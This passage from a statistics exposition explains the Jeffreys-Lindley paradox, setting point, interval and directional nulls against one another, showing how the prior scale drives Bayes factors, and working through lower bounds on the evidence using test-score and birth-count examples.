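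This difference arises because the unit-information prior takes its scale from the spread of single observations, so τ is 1.2 in one case and 5 in the other, even though the two experiments measured the quantity equally well. The number of observations matters only through the ratio of τ to s. At a z of 1.96, the evidence favors the null once τ is more than about 6.4 times s, however the experimenter achieved that precision.

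Cousins therefore states the conditions for the paradox without mentioning sample size. They involve three widths, all measured in the units of the parameter:

- the width of the null, meaning how far the parameter could be from the exact value while the null still counts as true
- the standard error, s
- the prior scale under the alternative, τ

The conflict can arise when the null's width is far smaller than s and s is far smaller than τ. In the example with 10,000 people, s is 0.15 and τ is 15. A null that allowed the region's mean to be anywhere from 99.99 to 100.01 would give almost the same Bayes factor as the point null, but one that allowed 99.5 to 100.5 would not.

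This version also covers experiments with no obvious sample size. A particle detector's precision depends on the number of collisions recorded, calibration and uncertainties in theory. Errors that more data cannot reduce may stop s from shrinking towards zero. Cousins argues that the paradox remains even then, because it requires only a range over which B01 grows in proportion to τ/s at a fixed z.

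The prior scale must also stay the same as the sample grows. If τ were always three standard errors, for example, a z of 1.96 would give a B01 of 0.56 at every sample size, so the Bayes factor would never favour the null at that z. Lindley showed that the shape of a fixed prior hardly matters, as long as the density under the alternative does not rise towards infinity too quickly near the null value.

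Finally, z must fall inside the disputed range. Even with a sample of a million, both methods reject the null when z is 6, because 6 is far above the break-even value of 3.72.

### What happens to z as data accumulate

If the true value differs from the null by a fixed amount d, then as a single experiment grows, the estimate approaches the true value and s shrinks, so z grows roughly as d√n/σ rather than staying at 1.96. Its square grows in proportion to n, while the break-even value of z² grows only as ln n, so z² eventually exceeds it.

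Suppose the region's true mean is 100.3, which is 0.02σ from the null. The expected z is 0.2 with 100 people, 2.0 with 10,000, 6.3 with 100,000 and 20 with a million. The expected z enters the disputed range at about 9,600 people and leaves it at about 25,000. In any one sample, chance moves z up or down by about 1. With 100,000 people, a typical B01 is below one millionth, and the two methods agree that the mean is not 100.

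If the null is true, z varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at every sample size, while B01 tends to rise with √n. With 10,000 observations, an estimate one standard error from the null gives a B01 of about 61. Jeffreys compared this with a familiar experience in physics, where a doubtful effect gets smaller every time the measurements improve. A researcher with a z of 2.0 can apply the same idea by doubling the sample. On average, the z for the combined data will rise to 2.8 if the true departure equals the first estimate, and fall to 1.4 if the null is true.

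*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* concludes that a constant z in ever larger samples is of no statistical interest. Both methods are consistent in that they detect any real departure, given enough data. This is a good answer to the worry that one of them must go wrong in the long run, but it does not help someone with a single large sample and a z of 2.3, which either chance or a very small real departure could have produced. When the null is true, however, the significance test is consistent only if alpha falls as the sample grows, because a fixed threshold keeps the Type I error rate constant, as *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* points out.

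The same behaviour of z explains why Lindley was not very worried about researchers who stop once a result is significant. Someone who tests after every observation and stops only when the result is significant at the 5% level will eventually get there with probability one, even if the null is true. Reporting the final p-value as if the sample size had been fixed would be cheating. But if the null is true, reaching the threshold tends to take a large sample, and in a large sample a result that only just reaches it favours the null. If the effect is real, the result tends to reach the threshold in a small sample, where the same z counts against the null. Lindley noted that this holds on average and that mistakes still occur.

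### A quick check from the p-value and sample size

A reader can estimate the Bayes factor without the full formula. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, recommend a rule for two-sided p-values up to 0.10:

B01 ≈ 3 × p × √n

The rule takes the large-sample formula for the unit-information prior, √n × exp(−z²/2), and replaces the exponential with 3p. At a p-value of 0.05, the exponential is 0.146 and 3p is 0.15. For the birth counts, with a p-value of 0.023 and 98,451 births, the rule gives about 22, compared with 24 from the unit-information formula and 19 from the uniform prior.

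Setting the rule equal to 1 shows that the two verdicts differ on a significant result when its p-value is greater than 1/(3√n). This threshold is 0.033 for 100 observations and 0.0033 for 10,000.

The rule increasingly understates the support for the null as the p-value falls, because the exponential is 3.6 times the p-value at 0.01 and 4.5 times at 0.001. For a p-value of 0.005 and 100 observations, the rule gives odds of 6.7 to 1 against the null, while the unit-information formula gives 4.9 to 1. For p-values below about 0.01, converting the p-value to z and using the formula is better.

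Aust and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the approximation:

- The estimate is approximately normally distributed, which is usually true in large samples.
- The prior under the alternative is smooth, has a finite total mass and gives some density to the observed estimate.
- The standard error is small compared with the prior scale, or the prior is nearly flat around the estimate.
- Any other unknown quantities in the model either have vague priors or carry no information about the parameter under test.
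- The p-value has not already been adjusted for multiple comparisons.

The sample size in the rule is the effective sample size, which can be much smaller than the number of people in the study. For a comparison of two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, it is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). Two groups of 10,000 therefore count as 5,000 observations, and a p-value of 0.04 gives a B01 of about 8.5. Using all 20,000 people would wrongly double it to 17. When the groups are very unequal, the effective sample size is close to the size of the smaller group, so 100 patients compared with 100,000 controls count as about 100 observations. In a study of matched pairs, it is the number of pairs.

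Aust and colleagues tested the approach on 704 published t-tests, mostly from psychology. They converted each p-value and effective sample size into an approximate Bayes factor and compared it with a standard default Bayes factor for t-tests. Both used the same Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal. The two differed by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples, where the approximation understated strong evidence for the alternative. The approximation was also close to the Bayes factors in 39 published comparisons of two proportions.

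These comparisons used a fuller version of the approximation, not the 3p√n shortcut. They show that a p-value and a sample size are enough to recover a Bayes factor once the prior is chosen, but not that the prior was sensible. An error of up to a factor of 3 also matters near the break-even point, where an estimated B01 of 2 could correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.7 to 6. The shortcut can still identify a clear conflict, such as a p-value of 0.04 from a million observations, for which it gives a B01 of 120. A result between about a third and 3 is best treated as favouring neither hypothesis by much.

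## Choosing the null: an exact value, a small range or a direction

An analyst has to decide what the null hypothesis is before choosing a prior or a threshold. The calculations so far have tested a single exact value, but many researchers care more about whether a parameter is close to that value, or whether it is above or below it. These questions can have very different answers. In the test-score example, a sample mean of 100.3 from 10,000 people favours a true mean of exactly 100 by 13.5 to 1. Suppose the analyst instead gives exactly 100 no probability of its own and uses only the normal prior with a standard deviation of 15 points. The same scores then give a 91% probability that the true mean is within half a point of 100, and a 98% probability that it is above 100.

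### When one value is special

A point null makes most sense when a known mechanism produces one exact value. Lindley gave the example of genetic linkage, as in Haldane's *Primula*. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked, so their cross-over proportion is exactly one half. Lindley thought that the exact prior probability of this value mattered less than the fact that it is special and holds for most pairs of genes.

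His other example was the telepathy experiments of Soal and Bateman. He argued that anyone testing a subject should assign the chance success rate of 1/5 a probability equal to their degree of belief that the subject has no special powers. He admitted that prejudice about telepathy made this example less convincing than the genetic one.

Jeffreys had a more general argument, which he developed with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch between 1919 and 1923. It began with a calculation by the philosopher C. D. Broad. Suppose there are a million apple trees, and the number bearing apples is equally likely beforehand to be anything from zero to a million. Someone inspects 1,000 trees and finds apples on every one. If all m trees inspected out of n bear apples, the probability that all n do is (m + 1)/(n + 1), which here is only about 0.1%. To become confident that every tree bears apples, one would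 have to inspect nearly all of them.

Wrinch and Jeffreys thought this absurd, and concluded that a general law needs a prior probability that does not shrink as the population grows. If the law starts with a probability of one half, the same 1,000 trees raise it to 99.9%, because apples on all 1,000 are certain under the law but have a probability of only 1 in 1,001 under Broad's uniform prior. A smooth prior over a continuous parameter has the same defect in an extreme form. It gives every exact value a probability of zero, which no data can raise.

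Jeffreys also defended point nulls because of their use in prediction. In an example that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, a geneticist who expects a 3:1 ratio breeds 459 offspring of one type and 137 of the other, compared with the 447 and 149 expected under 3:1. The difference is 1.1 standard errors, and a uniform prior gives a B01 of about 12 in favour of 3:1. Jeffreys pointed out that a geneticist would predict the next experiment from 3:1, not from 459:137. The geneticist can retain the null without claiming that it is certainly true.

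### Doubts about exact nulls

Outside genetics and physics, such values are harder to find. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, say that vitamin C surely has some effect on the common cold, however tiny. They doubt even the telepathy null, because minor biases in an experiment can move the success rate slightly away from its theoretical value. Mrs Stewart, the best-known of Soal and Bateman's subjects in Lindley's paper, guessed correctly in 9,410 of 37,100 trials (25.4%). Lindley calculated a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ that her true rate was 1/5 and called the evidence for her powers "rather strong". But his calculation rules out only a success rate of 1/5, and leaked cues, recording errors or cheating could also have raised her rate. Even a trivial flaw matters in a large enough experiment. One that raised the rate from 20% to 20.1% would give an expected z of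 2 in 640,000 trials.

Cousins collects opinions on whether an exact null can be believed. The psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that in typical applications the null "is known by all concerned to be false from the outset". The statistician Joseph Kadane reported in 1987 that he had spent 15 years looking for a null he might seriously believe and had found only one, in a test of an astrologer. Cousins replies that physicists do believe some of their nulls. Most think the mass of the photon is exactly zero, and they put great effort into calibrating their detectors so that instrumental biases are not mistaken for new physics. Lindley granted that researchers perhaps more often want to know only whether the null is approximately true.

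José Bernardo, a Bayesian who rejects Bayes factors in favour of his own method, objects that in large samples a lump of prior probability on the null can lead the Bayes factor to support a false null. This tends to happen when the true value is only a few standard errors from the null. If the region's true mean were 100.3, for example, about 85% of samples of 10,000 people would give a B01 above 1.

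Jeffreys's argument from prediction addresses only part of Bernardo's objection. Predicting from the null is more accurate on average than predicting from the sample mean when the true departure from the null is smaller than one standard error, and less accurate when it is larger. The objection is therefore strongest for true departures of between one and about three standard errors. With 10,000 people, these are departures of 0.15 to 0.45 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, so wrongly favouring the null rarely matters unless such small differences are important.

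Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argues that the paradox is a conflict between statistical and practical significance. He considers 104,490,000 trials with a success rate of 0.500177. The 99% confidence interval runs from 0.50005 to 0.50030 and excludes 0.5, although few people would care about so small a difference. He attributes the conflict to using an exact value to represent a small range of acceptable values, and proposes accepting the null whenever the confidence interval overlaps that range.

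The diagnosis is partly right, since a significance test measures distance only in standard errors and does not account for practical importance. But the exponential term in the Bayes factor also measures distance only in standard errors. With enough data, a Bayes factor for a point null will also reject the null over a trivial departure, as in the earlier example of 100,000 people and a true mean of 100.3. This shared limitation cannot by itself explain why the two tests disagree.

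The overlap rule also accepts the null more easily when a study is imprecise. With 100 people and a sample mean of 103, the 95% interval runs from 100.1 to 105.9. This overlaps a range of 99.5 to 100.5, so the rule accepts the null even though the true mean could well be five points above 100. Wijayatunga's general formula sets the width of the acceptable range as a percentage of the null value, so the range shrinks to a point when the null value is zero, the most common choice in practice.

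### Does the paradox need a point null?

Lindley wrote that a concentration of prior probability on the null value was essential to the paradox, and many later authors agreed. Wagenmakers and Ly tested this by replacing the point null with a peri-null, a narrow normal distribution around the null value. Measured in units of σ, the standard deviation of one observation, the departure from the null value has variance g₀ under this null and a larger variance g₁ under the alternative. Sampling error adds 1/n to each variance, and the ratio of the two curves' heights at the estimate is

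B01 = √((1 + ng₁)/(1 + ng₀)) × exp(−(z²/2) × n(g₁ − g₀)/((1 + ng₀)(1 + ng₁)))

Setting g₀ to zero gives back the formula for a point null. If g₀ is above zero and n grows while z stays fixed, the exponential approaches 1 and B01 approaches

√(g₁/g₀)

The estimate is then so close to the null value, and so precise, that only the heights of the two priors at that value matter. In the next table, z is fixed at 1.96 and g₁ is 1, which gives the alternative a unit-information prior.

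| Sample size | B01, point null | B01, g₀ = 0.01 | B01, g₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 146 | 10 | 3.2 |

A result that rejects the exact value at the 5% level can therefore still support a null that puts no prior probability on any single value. In samples of 100 and 1,000, the peri-null with g₀ = 0.01 even gets more support than the point null, because it allows for small departures like the one observed. But this support has an upper limit. With even prior odds, a B01 of 3.2 gives the null a probability of 76%, and a B01 of 10 gives it 91%. For the null to reach the 95% in Lindley's strong contrast, the alternative's prior scale would have to be at least 19 times the null's.

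Wagenmakers and Ly conclude that the conflict remains but is bounded. However, their comparison uses the peri-null only for the Bayes factor, while the p-value still tests the exact null. On the test-score scale, a g₀ of 0.01 allows typical departures of 1.5 points from 100. The significance test rejects a mean of exactly 100, while the Bayes factor supports a mean within a few points of 100, and both conclusions can be true. If the p-value were also calculated under the peri-null, it would be 0.85 instead of 0.05 for the sample of 10,000, and these data would show no conflict.

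Berger and Delampady examine what happens when the p-value and the Bayesian posterior probability are calculated for the same fixed range. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the region's mean lies between 99.5 and 100.5, and a researcher tests a million people, so s is 0.015. The p-value against this range is 0.05 when the sample mean is about 100.525, just above the upper edge. With s this small, the lower edge is too far away to matter, so the range acts like the hypothesis that the mean is at most 100.5. If the prior is smooth across the upper edge, the posterior probability of the range is also about 5%.

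The agreement depends on that smoothness. Suppose the analyst spreads half the prior probability evenly over the range and the other half over everything outside it, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The prior density then drops about 37-fold at the edge, and the same sample mean gives the range a posterior probability of 66%. More data at the same p-value would not raise this figure much. Using a range therefore stops support for the null from growing without limit, but the significance test and the Bayesian analysis can still disagree.

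### When a point can stand in for a range

Researchers often test a point null because it is simpler, even if they have a small range in mind. Berger and Delampady worked out when the point approximates the range well. At a z of 1.96, and with a wide prior under the alternative, the point null gives a Bayes factor within about 10% of the one for the range if the range extends no more than 0.47 standard errors to either side. The p-value stays within 10% only up to 0.22 standard errors. Both limits shrink as z grows. As a rough guide, they consider a point null adequate if the whole range is no wider than half a standard error.

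This condition becomes harder to meet as the sample grows, because s shrinks and the range does not. Someone who regards a tenth of a point on the test as negligible has a range 0.2 points wide, from 99.9 to 100.1. An exact null of 100 can approximate that range in samples of up to about 1,400 people. The 95% contrast requires 16,818 observations under a unit-information prior, and with that many the approximation works only if the range extends no more than 0.03 points to either side of 100. For the birth counts, the range would have to lie between 49.96% and 50.04% boys.

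Berger and Delampady, who prefer Bayes factors to p-values, therefore consider the large-sample paradox of "questionable relevance" to most practical hypotheses. The exception is a null that is exact to well within the standard error, such as a photon mass of zero or the absence of linkage. Before calculating a Bayes factor, a reader with a significant result from a very large sample can ask whether departures much larger than a quarter of a standard error would still count as no effect for the purpose of the study. If they would, the point null is the wrong hypothesis to test.

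### Testing for a negligible effect

An equivalence test suits a researcher who wants to show that an effect is too small to matter. It reverses the usual burden of proof by making the null hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as some margin, in either direction. The researcher should fix this margin before seeing the data. In the common version, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against the margin in each direction, and declares equivalence if both reject. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. An imprecise study fails this test but would pass under Wijayatunga's overlap rule.

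With 10,000 test scores and a sample mean of 100.3, the 90% interval runs from 100.05 to 100.55. The region passes a test of equivalence to 100 with a margin of one point, but narrowly fails with a margin of half a point (p = 0.09).

The birth counts have a 90% interval from 50.1% to 50.6% boys. The share of boys differs significantly from 50%, but is also equivalent to 50% within a margin of one percentage point. Both results can hold because a difference can be real but small. Whether the margin is sensible depends on the question. It might suit someone planning school places, but a biologist would find it too coarse, since the ordinary surplus of boys is only 1.2 to 1.5 points.

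*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) sets out the Bayesian counterpart, a Bayes factor for the whole range. In the test-score example, the normal prior gives the range from 99.5 to 100.5 a probability of 2.7%, and the data raise it to 91%, so the odds on the range rise about 365-fold. The remaining 9% matches the p-value of the failed equivalence test, because both measure how likely a departure beyond the upper edge is. Changing the width of the prior would greatly change the factor of 365 but hardly affect the 91%.

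By the same calculation, the posterior probability of the range from 99.99 to 100.01 is 13.57 times its prior probability, close to the Bayes factor of 13.54 for a null of exactly 100. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) proves, for the models it studies, that this ratio approaches the point-null Bayes factor as the range narrows.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of proposals for reforming statistics, warns against substituting a Bayes factor for an equivalence test, or the reverse. A Bayes factor can favour an effect of exactly zero because the alternative predicted the data poorly, so it does not show that the effect is negligible. Nor does an equivalence test show that the effect is exactly zero, since any sufficiently small effect would give the same result.

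### Testing for direction

In many experiments the question is which of two options is better. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, argue that few experimenters want to conclude that "there is a difference". They want to conclude that the new treatment is an improvement. The null then covers every value on one side, such as all effects of zero or less, and the p-value counts only results in the other direction. (This is Roger Berger. James Berger wrote with Delampady and Sellke.)

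When the null is a direction, the two methods nearly agree. If the prior is flat, the posterior distribution is a normal curve centred on the estimate, with standard deviation s. The area under this curve beyond the null value equals the area under the null's curve beyond the estimate, because the two areas are mirror images. The one-sided p-value therefore equals the posterior probability that the true effect has the opposite sign to the estimate.

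A flat prior over the whole number line has infinite mass, but this is harmless here because the same density applies on both sides of the null value and cancels out. A proper prior gives nearly the same answer if it is wide compared with s, and the factor of √n that drives the paradox is absent. With 100 test scores and a z of 2.0, replacing the flat prior with the normal prior raises the probability of the wrong sign only from 0.0228 to 0.0233.

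Casella and Berger prove a more general result for normal data and some other symmetric distributions. Among all priors that are symmetric around the null value and never increase with distance from it, the lowest possible posterior probability of a one-sided null equals the p-value. For data from the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution, the lowest probability can fall below the p-value (0.119 for a p-value of 0.148), so a p-value can overstate the probability of the null as well as understate it.

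For the birth counts, the one-sided p-value is 0.012, so the probability that boys are the majority is 0.988 under a uniform prior with no lump at one half. Laplace asked how probable such a majority was in Paris. For most published results, a reader can halve the two-sided p-value to get the corresponding probability of the wrong sign, which is 2.5% for a result exactly at the 5% level.

The lump of prior probability, not the number of tails, separates this case from the paradox. Casella and Berger show this with a z of 1.645, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.05. If half the prior probability is at zero and the rest is above it, the posterior probability of zero is at least 0.21, however the analyst spreads the rest. They add that putting a given amount of probability all at zero favours the null more than any other way of distributing it over zero and the negative values. They therefore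 doubt that a 50% lump is impartial.

Berger and Delampady answer that a lump of prior probability on the exact value is natural when the hypothesis really is precise. They think one-sided questions usually call for a decision analysis, which weighs the consequences of each choice, rather than a test. The dispute is about whether the exact value should have any probability of its own, and that depends on the subject matter.

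### Sure of the sign, doubtful of the effect

The same Bayesian analysis can give answers that seem to conflict about whether an effect exists and which direction it has. Wagenmakers and Ly construct three data sets for a t-test. In each, the odds are 48 to 1 that the effect is positive, if there is an effect. They use a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.71 standard deviations for all three. The table adds the probabilities that follow from starting with even odds on whether there is any effect.

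| Sample size | t | B01 | No effect | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 65.3% | 1.4% |
| 82 | 2.11 | 1 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| 332 | 2.06 | 2 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.7% |

With 332 observations, the analyst is almost sure that the effect is positive if there is one, but thinks it twice as likely that there is no effect as that there is one. These beliefs are coherent because the 48 to 1 odds compare only the last two columns, and the probabilities in both can shrink as the probability of no effect grows. Similarly, a doctor can believe that a patient probably has no broken bone, but that any break is almost certainly in the left wrist.

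The growth again comes from the difference between an area and a height. Under the alternative, the probability of a negative effect is the area of the posterior curve below zero, which Wagenmakers and Ly hold at 2%. B01 is the curve's height at zero divided by the prior's height there. As the sample grows, the curve narrows and has to move closer to zero to keep 2% of its area below zero, so its height at zero rises. The posterior curve's height at zero is half the prior's with 20 observations, equal to it with 82 and double it with 332.

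If a chance of exactly one half has a prior probability of 50%, the birth counts give it a posterior probability of 95%, leaving 4.9% for a majority of boys and 0.06% for a majority of girls. The 0.988 probability of a majority of boys assumes that the chance is not exactly one half, and that assumption has a posterior probability of only about 5%. Jeffreys therefore allowed a tail area to be read as the probability that a difference has the opposite sign to its estimate, but only when there is "no question whether the difference is zero".

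Which probability matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A hospital choosing between two equally costly treatments can go by the sign of the difference alone, since it loses nothing by picking either one if they are equally good. If the new treatment costs more, the hospital also needs to know how large the benefit is, which neither the sign nor a test of exactly zero measures.

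## Choosing the prior under the alternative

The Bayesian result for a point null depends on the prior scale (tau), however large the sample. With a normal prior centred on 0.5, the 98,451 births give a B01 of 0.98 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.02, which is almost no evidence either way. If the standard deviation is 0.5, B01 is 24, which favours an even chance by 24 to 1.

The choice between these priors has almost no effect on an estimate of the share of boys. With no lump of probability on 0.5, both priors give a 95% interval from 0.5005 to 0.5067, because each is nearly flat across the narrow range of shares that fit the counts. Bayes's rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior density and then divides by the total, so a constant density cancels. The density doesn't cancel in the Bayes factor, because it appears only on the alternative's side of the ratio.

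Aust and colleagues show that, in large samples, changing the prior multiplies B01 by the ratio of the old prior density to the new one at the estimate. At the observed share of 0.5036, the densities of the two normal priors are 19.6 and 0.80, a ratio of about 25. This ratio does not depend on the sample size. With a hundred times as many births and the same z, the two values of B01 would be 9.6 and 241. Even when enough data have brought both values close to zero, the two analysts still differ by a factor of 25 on the strength of the evidence.

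The same proportionality appears in published work. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares several versions of the conversation with a baseline version. For one of them, doubling the prior standard deviation from 10 to 20 and then to 40 raised B01 from 4.56 to 9.11 and then to 17.70. Changing the width did not reverse the direction of the evidence for any version, but for this one the evidence for no difference looked almost four times as strong with the widest prior as with the narrowest.

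### Bartlett's correction and infinitely wide priors

Lindley used a flat prior over an interval of length L and left L out of his formula. With Bartlett's correction and even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null is

1 / (1 + (s√(2π)/L) × exp(z²/2))

The omission is harmless in Lindley's telepathy example, where the success rate must lie between 0 and 1. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, the statistician Maurice Kendall added in an editorial note that Lindley "agrees and apologizes".

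Under the corrected formula, widening the prior increases the support for the null without limit. In the test-score example, with 10,000 people and a sample mean of 100.3, B01 is 0.36 times L, so an interval 20 points long gives 7.2 and one of 200 points gives 72. Even a sample mean of 101.5, ten standard errors from the null value, would favour the null if the interval were longer than about 2 × 10²¹ points. Bartlett noted that a uniform prior over the whole number line, which might seem the most natural choice, gives the "silly answer" that the null is certain.

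Such a prior is improper, meaning its total mass is infinite. If an analyst uses it directly, instead of approaching it through longer and longer intervals, nothing determines the height of the flat line. A density of 1 per point on the test gives a B01 of 0.36, and a density of 10 per point gives 0.036. Both densities describe the same indifference between values and lead to the same estimate of the mean. The Bayes factor is therefore undefined until someone makes an arbitrary choice of height.

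Jeffreys had seen the difficulty in 1935. Wagenmakers and Ly quote his remark that if the range of possible values is effectively infinite, "we shall never be able to infer a systematic difference", however many observations there are. In 1948 he argued that a test needs a different prior from the one used for estimation, because a serious suggestion that a parameter is zero is already some reason to presume that it is fairly small.

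Jeffreys also thought the range did not need to be known accurately, because it affects the threshold only through its logarithm. Doubling tau raises the break-even z² by only about 1.4, but that can change which hypothesis a result in the disputed range favors. For the births, raising tau from 0.02 to 0.5 moves the break-even z from 2.26, just below the observed 2.27, to 3.39.

Christian Robert considers the warning about wide priors the real lesson of the paradox. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* points out that the formula for B01 is the same whether n is the sample size or the ratio of the prior variance to the variance of a single observation. Robert finds nothing paradoxical in the result, because the probability that the prior gives to any region near the data approaches zero as the prior widens. Someone who is completely undecided about the alternative also has no grounds for choosing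 it over a definite value.

Lovric objects that Lindley's formula could not have been about the width of the prior, because it does not contain L. This is right as history, but at a fixed z, B01 depends on tau and s only through their ratio, so making a wide prior ten times wider has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as many observations. Robert's warning shows that Lindley's conflict depends on how much probability the alternative gives to values near the estimate. It does not remove the conflict, which also arises with ordinary priors.

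### The birth counts under other priors

Among normal priors centred on 0.5, B01 for the births is lowest when tau is 0.0032, about twice the standard error. B01 is then 0.29, which is evidence of 3.5 to 1 against an even chance. As tau increases further, B01 rises, passing 1 when tau is about 0.0204. An analyst who expects departures from 0.5 of much less than two percentage points therefore finds evidence against the null, while one who expects larger departures finds evidence for it.

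A uniform prior centred on 0.5 gives a B01 of 1 when it runs from about 0.474 to 0.526. Its density is then 19.2, which equals the sampling density under the null at the observed share. With any prior that is nearly flat around the estimate, the data favour the alternative if the prior density there is above 19.2 and the null if it is below.

| Prior under the alternative | B01 | Probability of H0, from even prior odds |
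|---|---|---|
| Normal around 0.5, tau 0.0032 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Normal around 0.5, tau 0.012 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Uniform from 0.474 to 0.526 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Normal around 0.5, tau 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 19 | 95% |
| Normal around 0.512, standard deviation 0.005 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Normal around 0.512, standard deviation 0.002 | 27 | 96% |

The last two rows use what is known about human births. If the chance of a boy is not exactly a half, the obvious guess is the usual share of about 0.512. An analyst who centres the prior there also has to specify how far a city might differ from it. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the prior puts 95% of its probability between about 0.502 and 0.522, which includes the observed 0.5036. B01 is then 0.91, so the counts barely favour either hypothesis.

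With a standard deviation of 0.002, the range is 0.508 to 0.516. After allowing for sampling error, the observed share is 3.3 standard deviations below the centre of this prior, compared with 2.27 standard errors above the null value. B01 is 27 because the alternative predicted the counts even worse than the null did, not because an even chance fits well. Narrowing the prior further raises B01, up to the 80,000 to 1 already found for a share of exactly 0.512.

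With this centre, the standard deviation most favourable to the alternative is about 0.008, which gives a B01 of 0.67. Informed priors centred on the usual share therefore never give evidence stronger than 1.5 to 1 against an even chance, although the significance test rejects it. National shares vary so little that a standard deviation of 0.002 would describe them fairly, but the Paris baptisms and foundlings suggest a value closer to 0.005 for a single city.

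A reader who does not want to commit to a centre can at least choose a realistic scale. A prior centred on 0.5 with a tau of 0.012 matches the size of the ordinary surplus of boys and gives a B01 of 0.61.

### The most that a result can count against the null

In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage derived a lower bound on B01 that holds for every prior under the alternative. The prior most favourable to the alternative puts all its probability on the best-fitting value, so the bound is exp(−z²/2), the ratio from the earlier discussion of selection. For the births, this is 0.077, or 13 to 1 against the null. This prior is hardly a fair choice, since the analyst would have had to guess the observed share in advance.

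In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) added lower bounds for more reasonable families of priors. If the prior must be symmetric around the null value, the best choice puts half its probability on the estimate and half on its mirror image, and the bound roughly doubles. If the density also cannot increase with distance from the null, the best choice is a uniform prior over a short interval. Edwards and colleagues had already found that the lower bound for normal priors is z × exp(−(z² − 1)/2) when z is above 1.

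| Priors allowed | Best prior for the alternative, births | Lowest B01, births | Lowest B01 at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | All on 0.5036 | 0.077 (13 to 1 against H0) | 0.15 (6.8 to 1) |
| Symmetric | Half on 0.5036, half on 0.4964 | 0.15 (6.5 to 1) | 0.29 (3.4 to 1) |
| Symmetric, never rising away from 0.5 | Uniform from 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.24 (4.2 to 1) | 0.41 (2.4 to 1) |
| Normal around 0.5 | tau of 0.0032 | 0.29 (3.5 to 1) | 0.47 (2.1 to 1) |

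Thomas Sellke and colleagues proposed a bound in 2001 that needs only the p-value. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its density is 1. If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more common, which a density of ξp^(ξ−1) can represent, with ξ between 0 and 1. For a given p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37, the value of ξ that makes this density highest is −1/ln p. Dividing the null's density by that maximum gives

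lowest B01 = −e × p × ln p

At a p-value of 0.05, this lower bound on the Bayes factor for the null is 0.41, so the evidence against the null is at most 2.46 to 1. For the birth data the bound is 0.24, which limits the evidence to about 4 to 1. Both figures are very close to those for priors that are symmetric about the null and never increase with distance from it. At a p-value of 0.005, the evidence against the null is at most 13.9 to 1.

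None of these bounds depends on the sample size, so a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence against a point null even in a small study, unless the analyst has a prior outside these families. Berger and Sellke calculate that, even with the symmetric prior most favourable to the alternative, the analyst would have to give the null a prior probability of only 15% for such a result to lower its posterior probability to 5%.

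A high lower bound on B01 shows that the data cannot be strong evidence against the null, but a low one does not show that they are. B01 has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as the prior widens. This unbounded growth causes Lindley's paradox, and only a limit on tau can prevent it.

### Subject knowledge and default priors

Berger and Sellke conclude that a test of a point null requires subjective judgement about the size of the effect. An analyst can base the scale of the prior on earlier studies, the effects of similar treatments or physical limits. *baymedr* (2019), which presents software for Bayes factors in clinical trials, notes that extremely large effects are improbable in most settings, so an analyst should not choose a very large scale. The prior is meant to describe the effects that a knowledgeable person would expect under the alternative before seeing the data,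 and one chosen because it looks neutral can easily fail to do so.

Analysts who lack such knowledge often use a default, such as the unit-information prior. It is easy to apply and gives different analysts the same answer, but its scale comes from the spread of single observations, which may have little to do with the likely size of an effect. For births, each of which is either a boy or a girl, the standard deviation of a single observation is 0.5. A normal prior with that scale puts 32% of its probability on impossible shares, below 0 or above 1.

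For a coin, Aust and colleagues describe a version of the unit-information prior that stays between 0 and 1, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. For the birth data, it gives a B01 of about 30. Its density is highest near 0 and 1, so it puts 41% of its probability on shares of boys below 10% or above 90%. No one familiar with births would expect such extreme shares. The prior would better suit something that tends to be nearly always present or nearly always absent.

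Psychologists often use the heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, which puts half of its probability within one scale unit of the null value. Popular software sets the scale at 0.707 standard deviations. For the births, that is a difference of 35 percentage points and gives a B01 of about 21. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* quotes Robert's complaint that the argument for heavy tails does not determine their scale.

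For the births, these defaults and the uniform prior all give a B01 between 19 and 30. They all spread the alternative over most of the possible range and so have a density near 1 at the observed share, which means their agreement is not independent confirmation. Berger and Sellke note that the shape of the prior seldom matters much, except for very extreme data, and the same is true here. Comparing a normal prior with a Cauchy prior of similar width therefore tests mainly the shape, which is the least important part of the choice.

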